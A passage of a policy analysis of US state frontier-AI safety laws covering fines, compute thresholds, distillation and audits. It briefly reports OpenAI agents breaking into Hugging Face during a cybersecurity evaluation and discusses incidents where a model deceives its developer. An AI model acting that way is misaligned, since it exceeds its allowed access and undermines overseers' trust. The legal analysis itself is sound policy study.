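Illinois also had less reason than California to worry about driving AI companies out, because none of the leading developers has its headquarters there and they employ few people in the state. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill without asking for a rewrite and said that Congress should pass similar legislation, according to the Daily Herald.

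One case can't show which of these reasons mattered most. Michigan's HB 4668, which also requires audits, may help separate them. If Michigan's legislators drop the audit requirement even though OpenAI still supports such rules, company endorsements matter less than they seemed to in Illinois. CSIS thinks legislators could well remove the requirement as the bill advances.

### What a violation costs

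New York and Illinois follow California in leaving penalties for breaches of the safety duties to the Attorney General and giving injured people no new right to sue. Neither the earlier print of the New York bill nor the version that passed gave the public a right to sue, so lobbyists did not remove one.

The maximum fine is small for any company that has to pay it. A developer that only just meets the revenue threshold earns $500 million a year, so a $1 million fine takes

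$1 million / $500 million = 0.2%

of its yearly revenue, or about 18 hours' worth. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the same fine is about ten minutes' worth.

What matters for deterrence is how the fine compares with the gain from breaking the rules. Suppose that a developer has promised in its framework to run a set of tests, that running them would delay a new model by a month, and that the month's delay would cost it $4 million. If the developer expects a 50% chance of getting caught, the expected fine for skipping the tests is

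0.5 × $1 million = $0.5 million,

so it gains by skipping them. Under the original RAISE Act, with its $10 million maximum, the expected fine would have been $5 million, and running the tests would have been cheaper. These are invented figures, and they assume that a court would impose the maximum. A much more valuable model would make either fine look small. SB 1047 dealt with this better, because its fines rose with the cost of training. A first violation involving a model that took $1 billion of computing to train could have cost $100 million.

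A state could collect more by proving several violations, but none of the three laws counts each day of a continuing breach of the safety duties as a separate violation. Bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit may deter companies more than the fine does. The original RAISE Act also let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction, which could have stopped a release. The amended act provides only for penalties, although it leaves remedies under other laws in place.

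Smaller developers face even less risk of penalties. A company with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must publish a basic report on it, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But in all three states, the clauses that set penalties for breaking these duties apply only to large developers.

By December 2026 only SB 53 had been in force long enough to support an enforcement action.

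On 16 November California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleged that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. That allegation resembles a negligence claim more than a claim under SB 53, which sets no general standard for safeguards. To win a penalty under SB 53, the state would have to prove a narrower violation, such as that OpenAI broke its own framework, misled the public about its risks or failed to file a required report.

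It would be hard to prove that the law required a report. A break-in that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage is a critical safety incident only if the model deceived its own developer in the way the law describes, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, so lawyers could argue at length about whether the exception for tests applied. The original RAISE Act would have fitted the event much better, because it required a report when a frontier model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk.

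The public may not learn how often companies report incidents to California, because the reports are confidential. The state must publish anonymised summaries every year from 1 January 2027.

### Models below the threshold

New York and Illinois copied SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations and its way of counting them, which adds later changes to the original training run. If a company spends 7 × 10^25 operations on a base model and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is

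7 × 10^25 + 4 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26,

and the finished model is covered, although neither stage would have been enough alone.

The rule doesn't mention computing that a company spends on a different model. A developer could train a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations and then use its answers to train a smaller one with 2 × 10^25, a technique called distillation. The smaller model may have many of the larger one's abilities, but its own training falls well below the threshold. The original RAISE Act would have covered the smaller model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. CSIS doubts that this clause would have worked for long, since developers may find other ways to build small but dangerous models. That is a reason to add a broader test, but New York's amendments removed the clause without adding one.

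Kaplan disclosed that some Claude models fall below the threshold, so Anthropic's safety framework does not legally have to cover them. California and Illinois encourage but do not require Anthropic to report a critical incident caused by one of these models. Anthropic may well do both anyway, but the laws were supposed to make such practices compulsory.

Outsiders would also struggle to check which models the laws cover. According to CSIS, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the computing used to train major models, listed only three above 10^26 operations in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. None of the three laws requires developers to publish how much computing they used. A company that decides its model is below the threshold can publish nothing, and an Attorney General who suspects otherwise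 has to investigate.

Epoch's list had about fifteen more models between 10^25 and 10^26. Lowering the threshold to 10^25, the level at which the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models begin, would have raised the number covered from three to about eighteen. The revenue test would still have protected small companies from most of the duties. But a lower threshold would go out of date too, so a power to designate particular models, which the EU also has, would probably last longer.

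No state official has that power. New York's office and the Illinois emergency management agency, like California's Department of Technology, can only recommend changes, starting in 2028 and 2029.

### Failure or first step

People who see these laws as failures can point to SB 53's own findings, which acknowledge that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks. A law that mostly requires what companies already do improves safety only where the existing practice is good or where a company would otherwise have abandoned it. CSIS cites a review by SaferAI, a group that rates companies' risk management, in which the best company scored 34%.

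Anthropic chose to limit access to its Mythos model. CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled it to do so, and that another company might have released a similar model for commercial reasons. SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act could have required developers to limit access if the risk was unreasonable. Under the laws that passed, a developer could have released the model to everyone after publishing a summary of its risks.

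Bores is more hopeful. He told City & State that New York had shown SB 53 to be "merely a first step". Gounardes has said he will try again on what he gave up. The laws that followed SB 53 partly support them. New York shortened California's reporting deadline, tripled the fine for repeat violations and created an office with power to make rules. Illinois then kept the shorter deadline and the higher fine, and added audits.

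Illinois also tried to keep a weaker federal law from replacing its own. A developer may comply with a designated federal law instead, but only if that law requires comparable audits. California and New York have similar clauses that cover only incident reporting. Congress could still override the Illinois law, but if it left state laws in place, companies that wanted a single set of rules would have a reason to ask for federal audits.

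So far, later states have strengthened only the duties to produce information. None has restored the ban on unsafe releases, or the $10 million fine and injunctions in the original RAISE Act. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which other bills moved towards its terms once it became the benchmark. Illinois added audits to those terms, but this is weak evidence that a state could restore a ban, because OpenAI and Anthropic supported the audits and have not supported a state power to stop releases.

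The hopeful view therefore depends on legislators asking for more once they have better information. If an auditor reported that a company had skipped its promised tests, legislators would have a specific problem to fix, which SB 1047's supporters never had. The first Illinois audits will cover 2028, and the state's emergency management agency must send its first recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2029. The agency may have only one round of audits to judge by, or none if the companies finish late.
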